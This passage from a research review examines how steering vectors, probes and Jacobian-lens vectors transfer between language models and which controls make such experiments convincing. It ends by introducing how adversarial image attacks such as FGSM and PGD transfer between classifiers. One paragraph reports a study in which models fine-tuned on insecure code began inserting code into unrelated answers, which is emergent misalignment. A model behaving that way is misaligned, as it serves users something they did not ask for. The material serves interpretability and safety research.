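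The German result is strong evidence that the two models share the relevant direction. An arbitrary vector might well disrupt a model's English, but it would be very unlikely to make the model answer in German four times out of five. Across all 20 languages, vectors moved into the smaller model worked much less often, 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with 54 per cent for its own vectors. For nine languages, the transferred vector worked at most 6 per cent of the time, while the smaller model's own vector worked 19 to 72 per cent.

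A vector from another model can work better than a model's own. In the larger model, its own French vector worked 9 per cent of the time, while the smaller model's worked 69 per cent of the time. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese followed the same pattern. The larger model could evidently be steered into these languages from this layer, but its own difference of means steered it poorly.

Chen and colleagues used the same maps to transfer whole sets of features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, each with its own direction. They mapped the large model's activation down to the small model, applied the small model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back up. Because both maps are affine, the three steps together form a new autoencoder for the large model. In Gemma, the original autoencoder left 21 per cent of the variance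 in activations unexplained, and the transferred one left 42 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable because the small model has fewer dimensions, so its features can't span the larger space.

They also found that structural features in GPT-2, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly. Larger models may therefore keep much the same grammatical features as smaller ones while adding more specific features for meaning.

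Steering vectors can transfer between models of very different sizes within the same family. *VERS* (2026) took a vector that shortens reasoning and reduces expressions of doubt in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and used a linear map to transfer it to larger Qwen3 models. The vector had the same effect on every larger model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, with its strength tuned separately for each.

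### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

Huang and colleagues transferred steering vectors between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which come from two developers. The transferred vectors did about as well as the models' own. The table shows two of their eleven concepts. GPT-4o mini rated the happiness of the output from 0 to 10, and the hallucination figures are the probability the model assigned to a hallucinated answer.

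| Concept | Target | No steering | Own vector | Vectors from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Llama2 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 and 8.9 |
| Happiness | Qwen2 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.3 and 7.7 |
| Happiness | Llama3.1 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 9.3 and 7.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama2 | 81.4% | 89.6% | 89.8% and 89.8% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2 | 52.1% | 62.2% | 62.2% and 62.0% |
| Hallucination | Llama3.1 | 33.3% | 32.8% | 32.7% and 33.0% |

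The transferred vectors match the target's own even where the target's own vector fails, as with hallucination in Llama3.1. This match is less impressive because Huang and colleagues fitted the maps on the same texts that defined the steering vectors. If there are fewer texts than the source model's thousands of dimensions, a least-squares map can usually send the source's activation for each text exactly to the target's activation for that text, even if the target's activations are random numbers. The map then also sends the source's average for happy texts to the target's average for happy texts, and likewise for unhappy texts, so the difference between the source's averages becomes the difference between the target's, which is the target's own steering vector.

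Huang and colleagues also compared the fitted map with a random one, but this does not remove the problem, because a random map contains no information about the target's activations. A better test is to fit the map on texts about one concept and use it to transfer the steering vector for another. They report that this works too, and conclude that different concepts share one linear map between two models. This result is better evidence for shared geometry than the close match in the table.

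Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also transferred steering vectors between language models, using maps trained on each task's own data. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. A nonlinear map can more easily reproduce the target model's activations on the texts the map was trained on, so the objection to the Huang experiment applies here at least as strongly.

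### What a random vector would have done

Each common control for steering transfer rules out a different explanation:

- The unsteered model shows how often the behaviour occurs anyway.
- The target's own vector shows how large an effect to expect.
- A random vector of the same length shows whether any push of that size would have changed the behaviour.
- A random source vector, carried through the same map, shows whether the map sends everything towards directions to which the target is sensitive.
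- A map fitted on shuffled pairs shows whether it matters which activations the map matched.

Many experiments rely on the first two, which cannot distinguish the transfer of a concept from a general disturbance. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows that this distinction can change the conclusion. Syed trained four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. The steering vector was a model's activations after this training minus its activations before it.

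Within a model, subtracting the vector reduced the number of answers containing code by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random and orthogonal vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Syed then moved the vectors between models with a linear map. In six of twelve ordered pairs, the transferred vector reduced that number by 13 to 46, but random or orthogonal vectors of the same length did about as well in all six. Syed suggests that these reductions came from the target models' sensitivity to disturbance near the relevant direction, not from a concept shared with the source.

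Syed measured whether a behaviour stopped. A random disturbance can easily stop a behaviour, but it is much less likely to make a model answer in German. A missing random control is therefore a more serious gap in a study that suppresses a behaviour, such as the toxicity experiment by Lee and colleagues, than in one that produces a specific new behaviour.

### What the map has to have seen

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used stricter controls and more models, with 11 models from five families and between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Their steering vector makes a model decline harmless requests, so success means producing a behaviour that is otherwise rare. They included a target only if its own vector clearly worked, which left 100 ordered pairs. They then reported

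recovery = (effect of transferred vector − effect of no steering) / (effect of own vector − effect of no steering)

Recovery is 0 if the transferred vector does nothing and 100 per cent if it works as well as the target's own.

| Vector | Texts used to fit the map | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred | 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Transferred | Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless requests | 102% |
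| Transferred | Ordinary questions plus similar requests from other datasets | 88% |
| Transferred | School mathematics problems only | 2% |
| Random source vector | 5,400 ordinary questions | 0% |
| Random vector in the target | None | 1% |

The random vectors had almost no effect, so general disturbance cannot explain these results. Every row used the same source model and the same target model, and only the texts used to fit the map differed. A map fitted on mathematics problems transferred almost none of the steering effect, although the models' activations had an average CKA of 0.84 at the middle layers.

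A map fitted between two models can misdirect a steering vector even when the models are identical. Suppose both models represent the same two features in the same way, and the steering vector is (3, 4). If the texts used to fit the map vary along the first feature but not the second, they contain no information about where the second should go. Ridge regression, the method that Armstrong and colleagues used, penalises large weights, so it sends the second feature to zero. The map therefore turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), which is 53 degrees from the correct direction.

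Armstrong and colleagues measure this loss with a coverage score c, the share of the vector's length that remains after the part missing from the texts has been removed. In the example, c = 3/5. They prove that if the models are linearly related on the texts and on the concept, then the expected transferred vector differs from the target's own by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on how much the true relation between the models stretches this vector compared with others. If κ = 1, the coverage of 0.88 that they found for ordinary questions allows an angle of up to 28 degrees. Adding harmful and harmless requests raised the coverage to 0.995, which allows up to 6 degrees. In their experiments, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

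High coverage makes transfer work but also makes it less informative about shared geometry. Once the map's texts include harmful and harmless requests, the fit can use the target's own activations on both kinds, much as in the Huang experiment. Armstrong and colleagues found that 16 requests of each kind were enough for full recovery, but the same 32 requests were also enough to build a vector directly in the target with 97 per cent of the full effect. The 54 per cent recovery from ordinary questions (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 70 per cent) is therefore the most informative figure about geometry that the models share beyond the concept itself.

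Coverage may also explain the pattern in the language experiment. Chen and colleagues found that vectors transferred better for languages that were more common in the web text used to train their maps. A map trained on plenty of German and hardly any Latvian can transfer the German vector well and the Latvian one badly, even if both models represent both languages in the same way. They suspect a similar cause for their weak results with vectors that make a model follow general instructions, such as rules about format. They took those vectors from the end of a chat prompt, just after markers that show whose turn it is. These markers don't occur in ordinary web text, so the maps weren't trained on them. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, which made the vectors noisy even before transfer.

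Steering can also fail to transfer for reasons other than the map between models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied a direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates. The direction steered an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a model with the same architecture that was trained to reason at length. Further training can evidently change how a model responds to a direction.

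Small size alone seems less of an obstacle to transfer than it first appeared. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) reports in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* that transfer across architectures succeeds for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. But the two smallest targets that Armstrong and colleagues tested, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, had recoveries of 97 and 102 per cent, though only with maps fitted on data that included the relevant kinds of request.

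### Why steering tells more than a similarity score

Two models can have a high similarity score even if they represent a particular concept differently or their later layers don't respond to it. Steering with a transferred vector tests for both problems, because it works only if the map sends the concept to a direction that the target model's later layers treat in the intended way. The test is most informative when the concept is absent from the data used to build the map, as in Murphy and Brostow's elephant experiment.

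*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that a transferred emotion vector can steer a model even when it is not very similar to the model's own vector. The paper fitted maps between vision-language models using images, in some cases only 3,000 general photographs, and none of the emotion vectors or their labels. It then used these maps to transfer emotion vectors made from text. The transferred vectors had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own, but they steered the target selectively, both when added and when subtracted.

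A cosine of 0.2 between a transferred vector and the target model's own vector is far above chance, since random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.016. A fifth of the transferred vector's length lies along the target's own vector, so at five times the strength it would push the target as far in that direction as its own vector does. Whether this works depends on whether the rest of the vector disturbs the model. Finding that out takes a steering test, because the cosine doesn't measure it.

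Steering tests that use multiple-choice questions can also mislead, because a vector may simply make a model favour one label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steering meant to correct a model's reasoning often just biased it towards certain answers. The same problem could affect the hallucination results of Huang and colleagues and the preferences that Bello and colleagues measured. Lee and colleagues reduced the risk by shuffling the order of the answers. Such a bias is less likely to explain results from text that the model writes freely, as in the language experiment.

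The strength at which researchers compare two vectors can also change the result. If a transferred vector needs twice the strength of the target's own vector to have the same effect, it may seem useless at low strength and equally good at high strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem when comparing one vector's effect on a model in ordinary chat with its effect in an agent that uses tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent ranged from 7 to 111 per cent of the effect in chat, depending on the strength. Agarwal's study may have the same problem, because Pinto describes its measure as a win rate at a chosen strength. Comparisons between models should therefore cover a range of strengths. When Armstrong and colleagues did this with their best-covered maps, average recovery was 95 per cent, close to the 102 per cent they had found at a single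 strength.

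## Do models agree on how a concept is read, or on how it changes the output?

We can use a direction in a model's activations as a probe, to measure how strongly a concept is present in an input, or as a steering vector, to change the model's output. Two models might be similar in one of these uses and not the other, so we need to test each use separately. We also need different rules for transferring probes and steering vectors between models.

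### The two transfer laws

Suppose model B's activations are model A's multiplied by an invertible matrix M, so h_B = Mh_A. A steering vector v in model A then becomes Mv in model B, because it is a difference between two activations.

A probe w scores each activation in model A by the inner product w·h_A. The matching probe in model B must give the same input the same score. Since h_A = M⁻¹h_B, that score is w·(M⁻¹h_B) = (M⁻ᵀw)·h_B. The probe in model B is therefore M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M.

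For example, let M = diag(2, 1/2), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and let the vector (1, 1) be both the steering vector and the probe in model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (1, 1) | (2, 1/2) |
| Probe | (1, 1) | (1/2, 2) |
| Activation with the concept | (3, 1) | (6, 1/2) |
| Its probe score | 4 | 4 |
| Activation without the concept | (1, −1) | (2, −1/2) |
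| Its probe score | 0 | 0 |

A single direction in model A corresponds to two directions in model B, one for the probe and one for steering, about 62 degrees apart. If we used the steering law to map the probe into model B, we would get (2, 1/2), which gives the activation without the concept a score of 3.75 instead of 0.

The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so if M is a rotation, M⁻ᵀ = M and the two laws are the same. If M also scales everything by the same factor, the laws still give the same direction. They give different directions only when M stretches the space unevenly.

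### Fitting a separate reverse map

Real models often have different numbers of dimensions, in which case M has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore fit two maps. The forward map predicts B's activations from A's and transfers the steering vector. The reverse map predicts A's activations from B's, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

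w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

so the transferred probe is Nᵀw. The last term adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect which inputs score higher.

Even when models A and B have the same width, the map fitted from B to A is generally not the inverse of the map fitted from A to B. Suppose each model has one feature with variance 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear prediction of B's feature is 0.8 times A's. The best linear prediction of A's feature is also 0.8 times B's, rather than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, because part of the variation in B's feature is unrelated to A's.

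Chen and colleagues used the same two laws earlier, with a pair of maps trained to undo each other. They trained a probe on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied it to activations mapped into that model's space from a 160-million-parameter one. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. But their steering experiments used Gemma models, so their results don't show whether probes or steering vectors transfer better.

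### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Probes and steering vectors can also differ within one model. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements differ by (1, 1), but within each group the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. The usual steering vector is the difference of means, (1, 1). A good probe should rely less on the noisier second coordinate. Fisher's discriminant does this by dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives (1, 1/4). In general, Fisher's discriminant is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the groups.

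These two vectors automatically satisfy the two transfer laws. Under M = diag(2, 1/2), the difference of means becomes (2, 1/2), as the steering law predicts. The variances become 4 and 1, so the discriminant in model B is (2/4, (1/2)/1) = (1/2, 1/2). The probe law gives the same result, since M⁻ᵀ(1, 1/4) = (1/2, 1/2).

Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes,

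w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where a small λ takes full account of the covariance and a very large λ leaves only the difference of means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they adjusted the strength of each vector until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

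In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that probed best. For truthfulness, the direction that probed best, or nearly best, steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means barely distinguished true answers from false ones but still steered the model. A fair comparison between models should therefore use a direction that probes well when comparing how they read a concept, and one that steers well when comparing how the concept changes their output.

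### Probes transfer more reliably

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences, without any examples of the two concepts. They then transferred probes and steering vectors in both directions between each pair of the three models.

They measured probes by the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so they subtracted 0.5 and divided by the result for the target's own probe. For steering, they divided the transferred vector's effect by the effect of the target's own difference-of-means vector. The table gives both ratios.

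| From | To | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama | Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen | Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen | Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma | Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma | Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect. Probes kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 cases.

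Using the right law mattered most for Gemma. Probes moved into Gemma kept 86 to 91 per cent of their performance under the probe law, but only −10 to 17 per cent under the steering law. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma under the probe law had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one. This is strong evidence that the difference between the two laws matters in practice.

The evidence that models agree more on reading a concept than on changing the output is weaker. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a ratio of at least 80 per cent would count as strong sharing and one below 50 per cent as weak sharing. Only one of their 12 cases, the transfer of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, showed strong sharing for probes and weak sharing for steering. Two sentiment transfers into Qwen showed strong sharing for both. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio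 fell between the two thresholds. The cases are also not independent, since they involve only three models.

Part of the gap comes from a ceiling effect. The target's own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1, and near that ceiling a probe's score falls only a little even when the distance between the two groups shrinks a lot. If the groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe at 0.97 that loses a third of that distance still scores about 0.90, keeping 84 per cent of its above-chance performance. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the distance itself and found that transferred probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of it. That was more than the steering ratio in 9 of the 12 cases, all six for truthfulness but only three for sentiment.

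They also tested a concept further from the ceiling: whether a model would fail to answer a trivia question correctly in any of six attempts. Probes for this kept 82 to 92 per cent of the distance between the groups. The matching steering vectors, which make a model say that it doesn't know, kept 30 to 79 per cent of their effect. Probes did better for all six pairs of models, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole gap.

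Some of the steering loss may also come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13 to 47 per cent on texts about the concepts. Armstrong and colleagues' experiments in the previous section showed how much worse steering can get when a map is not fitted on the relevant kind of text. The same maps also transferred the probes, but nobody knows whether a poor fit harms probes and steering equally.

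A vector can also steer well without resembling the target model's own vector. Sentiment vectors moved into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had 72 and 70 per cent of the effect of Gemma's own difference-of-means vector, though their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. The steering ratio therefore measures whether a vector works in the target, not whether the two models' vectors have the same geometry.

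### The Jacobian lens

Murphy and Brostow used another kind of vector to test whether activations affect the output in similar ways across models. They calculated how a small change at one layer would alter the score of each word at the end of the network, rather than comparing texts with and without a concept.

A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in a function's input change its output. Here the input is the activation at some layer, and the output is the activation at the final layer. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over many texts and positions to give a single matrix J. If u is the vector that the model uses to score a word at the final layer, the word's lens vector is

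v = Jᵀu

Suppose J turns an activation (a, b) into the final activation (a, a + 2b), and the word's score is the second number. Then u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 2). Adding 0.1 to a raises the score by 0.1, while adding 0.1 to b raises it by 0.2. Of all pushes of the same length, one along v raises the score most. Researchers also use the lens to interpret other directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks words by the inner product of their lens vectors with a direction, to find out what the direction makes a model more likely to say.

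The lens measures an average effect, which may differ from the effect in a particular text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, persist over later words, and stay similar from one text to another. Two models could therefore have matching lens vectors and still respond differently when a word's meaning depends heavily on context.

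Lens vectors also complicate the distinction between the two transfer laws. A word's lens vector measures how much each small push to the activations raises the word's score, so it follows the probe law under a change of coordinates. But Murphy and Brostow also add lens vectors to activations, as one does with steering vectors. Suppose a word's lens vector is (1, 1) in model A, and model B's activations are model A's multiplied by diag(2, 1/2). The word's lens vector in model B is (1/2, 2), but the push that corresponds to adding (1, 1) in model A is (2, 1/2). The two vectors have the same length, but in model B adding the lens vector raises the word's score by 4.25, while adding the corresponding push raises it by 2. If the models differ only by a rotation, the two vectors are the same.

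### Rotating lens vectors between language models

To find out how close language models come to this ideal, Murphy and Brostow tested transfer in 56 source-target pairs drawn from 17 models in five families. The source and target always came from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on the lens vectors of 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words that shared no stems with the first 6,000.

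They judged a transferred vector by how it changed the probabilities of other words. Steering towards "dog", for example, should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburettor". They steered the target model once with the transferred vector and once with the model's own vector for the same word, then correlated the resulting changes in the probabilities of 2,499 other words.

| Map fitted on lens vectors | Middle layers | Late layers |
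|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Murphy and Brostow claim that a rotation recovers 92 per cent of what the best linear map transfers. This figure is the rotation's correlation divided by the best linear map's, and it is the same at both depths. Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs had correlations of zero or below, so the match depends on pairing the right words. The middle row shows that most of the remaining gap comes from differences in how far each model's vectors spread along its own axes. Once the spread is evened out, a rotation does almost as well as a map that can stretch and shear freely.

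Rotating the vector did not weaken its effect on the intended word. In late layers, the rotated vector raised the word's log-probability by 17.6 on average, as did the vector from the best linear map, compared with 17.3 for the target model's own vector.

Some of this agreement comes from the final layer, where models have similar vectors for scoring words. Linear maps fitted on those vectors alone gave a correlation of 0.68 at both depths. In a smaller set of models, about a quarter of the way through the network, they reached only 0.44 to 0.48, while maps fitted on lens vectors reached 0.85 to 0.86. The layers between that point and the final layer must therefore also have similar effects in different models.

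These correlations compare two vectors within the same target, so they don't directly measure whether the source and target respond alike. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own lens vector for a word, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51 between models from different families. For vectors made from average activations, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.68. So a rotation can map a source vector to nearly the right vector in the target even when the two models respond to their own vectors in noticeably different ways.

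### From text-only models to images

Murphy and Brostow extended the lens to Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model in the elephant example from the first section. Its vision encoder divides an image into patches and has no vocabulary of its own, so they calculated how changing a patch's representation would affect the word the model gives as its answer. This gives each word a lens vector in the space of patch representations.

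They fitted rotations, as in the elephant example, to bring vectors from four language models into Qwen3-VL-2B. Three of the four had been trained only on text. For each of 24 held-out pairs of objects, they added the difference between the two words' vectors to every patch. Qwen3-VL-2B then named the new object 87 per cent of the time, or 91 per cent with vectors from the text-only models. With its own vectors, it did so 99 per cent of the time.

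Whether the rotation or the best linear map worked better depended on the steering strength. At the strength best suited to each, the rotation succeeded 87 per cent of the time and the linear map 84 per cent. At the lower strength that suited the linear map, the rotation succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the linear map 85 per cent.

A crude vector might simply force the model to say "elephant" whatever the picture shows. Murphy and Brostow tested this in several ways:

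- They put two photographs of the same kind of object side by side and added the vector to only one half. Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half alone 92 per cent of the time.
- They asked about features of the object, such as whether it has legs or can fly. Where the old and new objects called for different answers, the model answered as it would for the new object 74 per cent of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt achieved this only 17 to 21 per cent of the time.
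- They added the vectors to unrelated photographs and to plain grey images. The model named the new object in 38 and 26 per cent of cases.

The first two results are good evidence that the vector changes how the model processes the picture. The last result suggests that the vector also makes the model somewhat more likely to output the word whatever the picture shows.

Lens vectors transferred better than average activations, but mostly because of the photographs used for the activations. In a comparison using the same 512 words, rotations of lens vectors worked 80 per cent of the time, and rotations of activations 41 per cent. The photographs often contained several objects, so an average for "dog" also included whatever else was in the pictures. With clean pictures of single objects, and a different set of words for fitting, the figures were 58 and 47 per cent. The original gap is therefore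 weak evidence that the models agree more about how to use a concept than about how to represent it.

The same approach worked less well in SDXL, a model that generates images from text. Rotated vectors from text-only models made it draw the new object in 55 per cent of images, compared with 66 per cent for the best linear map and 89 per cent for SDXL's own vectors.

### A rotation exists when steering responses agree

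Murphy and Brostow also prove when a rotation between two sets of lens vectors exists. If we push a model by one unit along the lens vector of word s, the score of word t rises, to a first approximation, by

v_t·v_s / |v_s|

Suppose the lens vectors for "dog" and "puppy" are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Moving one unit in the direction of "dog" raises the score of "dog" by 2 and that of "puppy" by 1. Multiplying these increases by the length of the "dog" vector, 2, gives the inner products 4 and 2. Doing this for every pair of words gives all the inner products, and therefore all the lengths and angles, leaving only the orientation of the whole arrangement unknown.

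So if two models have the same responses for every pair of words, and their lens vectors have the same relative lengths, a rotation combined with uniform scaling maps one model's lens vectors onto the other's. The converse also holds, because rotations preserve inner products. Murphy and Brostow apply this after subtracting each model's average lens vector.

This result implies that if a rotation closely fits two models' lens vectors, the models respond similarly to steering, at least for small pushes and on average over texts. Whether a rotation fits real models this closely is an empirical question. On a measure where 1 means an exact rotation, language models scored 0.77 in late layers, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. Their steering responses therefore agree well above chance but far from perfectly.

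### Why normalisation makes angles meaningful

This comparison would mean little if two copies of one model could behave identically but have different angles between their lens vectors. That could happen if a network could stretch a layer's representations and undo the stretch in the next layer, as in the first section.

Normalisation prevents this in the main stream of activations between a transformer's blocks. RMSNorm, a common type, rescales every activation to a fixed length before a block uses it. Suppose that length is 1 and we stretch the activations by diag(2, 1/2).

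| Activation | Normalised | Normalised after the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.97, 0.24) |

The next layer would need a matrix that turns every vector in the last column into the one beside it to undo the stretch. Only a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged works for the first two rows, and it can't correct the third. *SliceGPT* had already shown that rotations don't cause this problem.

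Murphy and Brostow prove that rotations, with or without uniform scaling, are the only linear changes that the next layer can undo after RMSNorm. LayerNorm, the other common type of normalization, also allows every coordinate of an activation to shift by the same amount, but this doesn't affect lens vectors. The model's computation therefore determines the angles between lens vectors, which don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

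However, normalisation doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles, since it constrains each model by itself. Murphy and Brostow also trained image classifiers with a different component in place of normalisation, and rotations transferred at least as large a share of the best linear map's effect as they had with normalisation. This test isn't decisive, because the replacement also rules out stretching some directions more than others. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world recover the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, but they leave testing this to future work.

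### Do the two studies conflict?

Sadeghi and Becker found that steering vectors often lose much of their effect in another model, while Murphy and Brostow found that a simple rotation does nearly as well as any linear map. The percentages in these results measure different things, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

| | Sadeghi and Becker | Murphy and Brostow, language models |
|---|---|---|
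| Vector | Difference of means between texts | Lens vector of a word |
| Map | Linear map fitted on activations for neutral texts | Rotation fitted on lens vectors of other words |
| Compared with | Effect of the target's own vector | Side effects achieved by the best linear map |
| Result | 44–93% | 92% |

A rotation can work almost as well as the best linear map even when both work much less well than the target model's own vector. For example, if a linear map transferred 60 per cent of a vector's effect and a rotation transferred 92 per cent as much as the linear map, the rotation would transfer only about 55 per cent of the effect.

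The maps' tasks also differed in difficulty. Murphy and Brostow fitted their map on the lens vectors of thousands of words and tested it on those of other words. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on encyclopaedia sentences and tested it on the difference between true and false answers, or between positive and negative reviews. Their steering vectors may also contain components that have little to do with the concept, as Gemma's did, whereas a lens vector is calculated from its effect on the output.

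Murphy and Brostow also ran an experiment closer to Sadeghi and Becker's. They made steering vectors for seven character traits from differences between average activations in four instruction-tuned models, including the same Llama and Gemma models. They transferred these vectors with rotations fitted on the activations for 6,000 words, excluding words for the traits. On average, the transferred vectors had 57 per cent of the effect of the target model's own vectors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 38 to 78 per cent. The average is within Sadeghi and Becker's range, so the two studies roughly agree when they transfer similar vectors and measure them against the same standard.

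Both studies also found that rotations preserve much of what linear maps transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between models, a rotation worked about as well as the probe law in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma, which kept 57 and 76 per cent of their performance with the rotation and 86 and 91 per cent with the probe law. But Sadeghi and Becker didn't use the rotation for steering, and Murphy and Brostow didn't test how well their vectors work as probes. To find out whether models agree more on reading a concept than on changing the output, one would have to test both roles for the same concepts and models, with maps that fit the concept's texts as well as they fit neutral ones.

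## Why do adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to fool a classifier. It often causes the same mistake in separately trained classifiers, including those with a different design or different training images. The transfer of steering vectors and probes involves a fitted map, which could produce part of the agreement by itself, but adversarial examples transfer without one.

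### How to fool a classifier

A classifier's loss J measures how badly it does on an image x with the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient ∇J shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

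x′ = x + ε sign(∇J)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack. It takes many small steps of this kind, and after each one pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε. To make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

Such small changes can work because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x from n pixel values, using weights with average magnitude m. Changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about εm√n if the weights have similar magnitudes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attack moves the score about 390 times as far as random noise does.

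### Any error or the same error

To measure transfer, researchers make adversarial examples on a source model and count how often they fool a target model. They can count any wrong answer, or only the wrong answer the attacker chose. A damaged image might make many models fail even if they have little in common, but two models choosing at random among 999 wrong labels would pick the same one only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Transfer of a chosen error is therefore much stronger evidence that the models respond to the same thing.

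Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured both rates on images that every model classified correctly before the attack. They attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested the altered images on three classifiers with other designs. The table shows the average success rate on those three for PGD and for OPS, the method that transferred best of the seven they tried. The limits are the most that any colour value could change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

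| Attack | Any error, limit 16 | Any error, limit 4 | Chosen error, limit 16 | Chosen error, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

PGD fooled ResNet-50 itself at least 99 per cent of the time under all four conditions, so the low figures come from a failure to transfer. How often attacks transfer depends heavily on the method, the size of the change and what counts as success.

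### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They minimised c|r| plus the loss for that label, and searched for the smallest c that still produced the error. In one demonstration, changes too faint to see made AlexNet label unrelated photographs as ostriches.

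They then tested whether these changes would also fool other networks. Using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they made adversarial examples with several classifiers and tested each set on the other classifiers. The table shows how often three of the networks misclassified the altered images. The size of a change is the root mean square change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

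| Change to the image | Size | Network with 100 units per layer | Network with 200 units per layer | Classifier built on an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Attack on the 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Attack on the autoencoder classifier | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Attack on a linear classifier with heavily penalised weights | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
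| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

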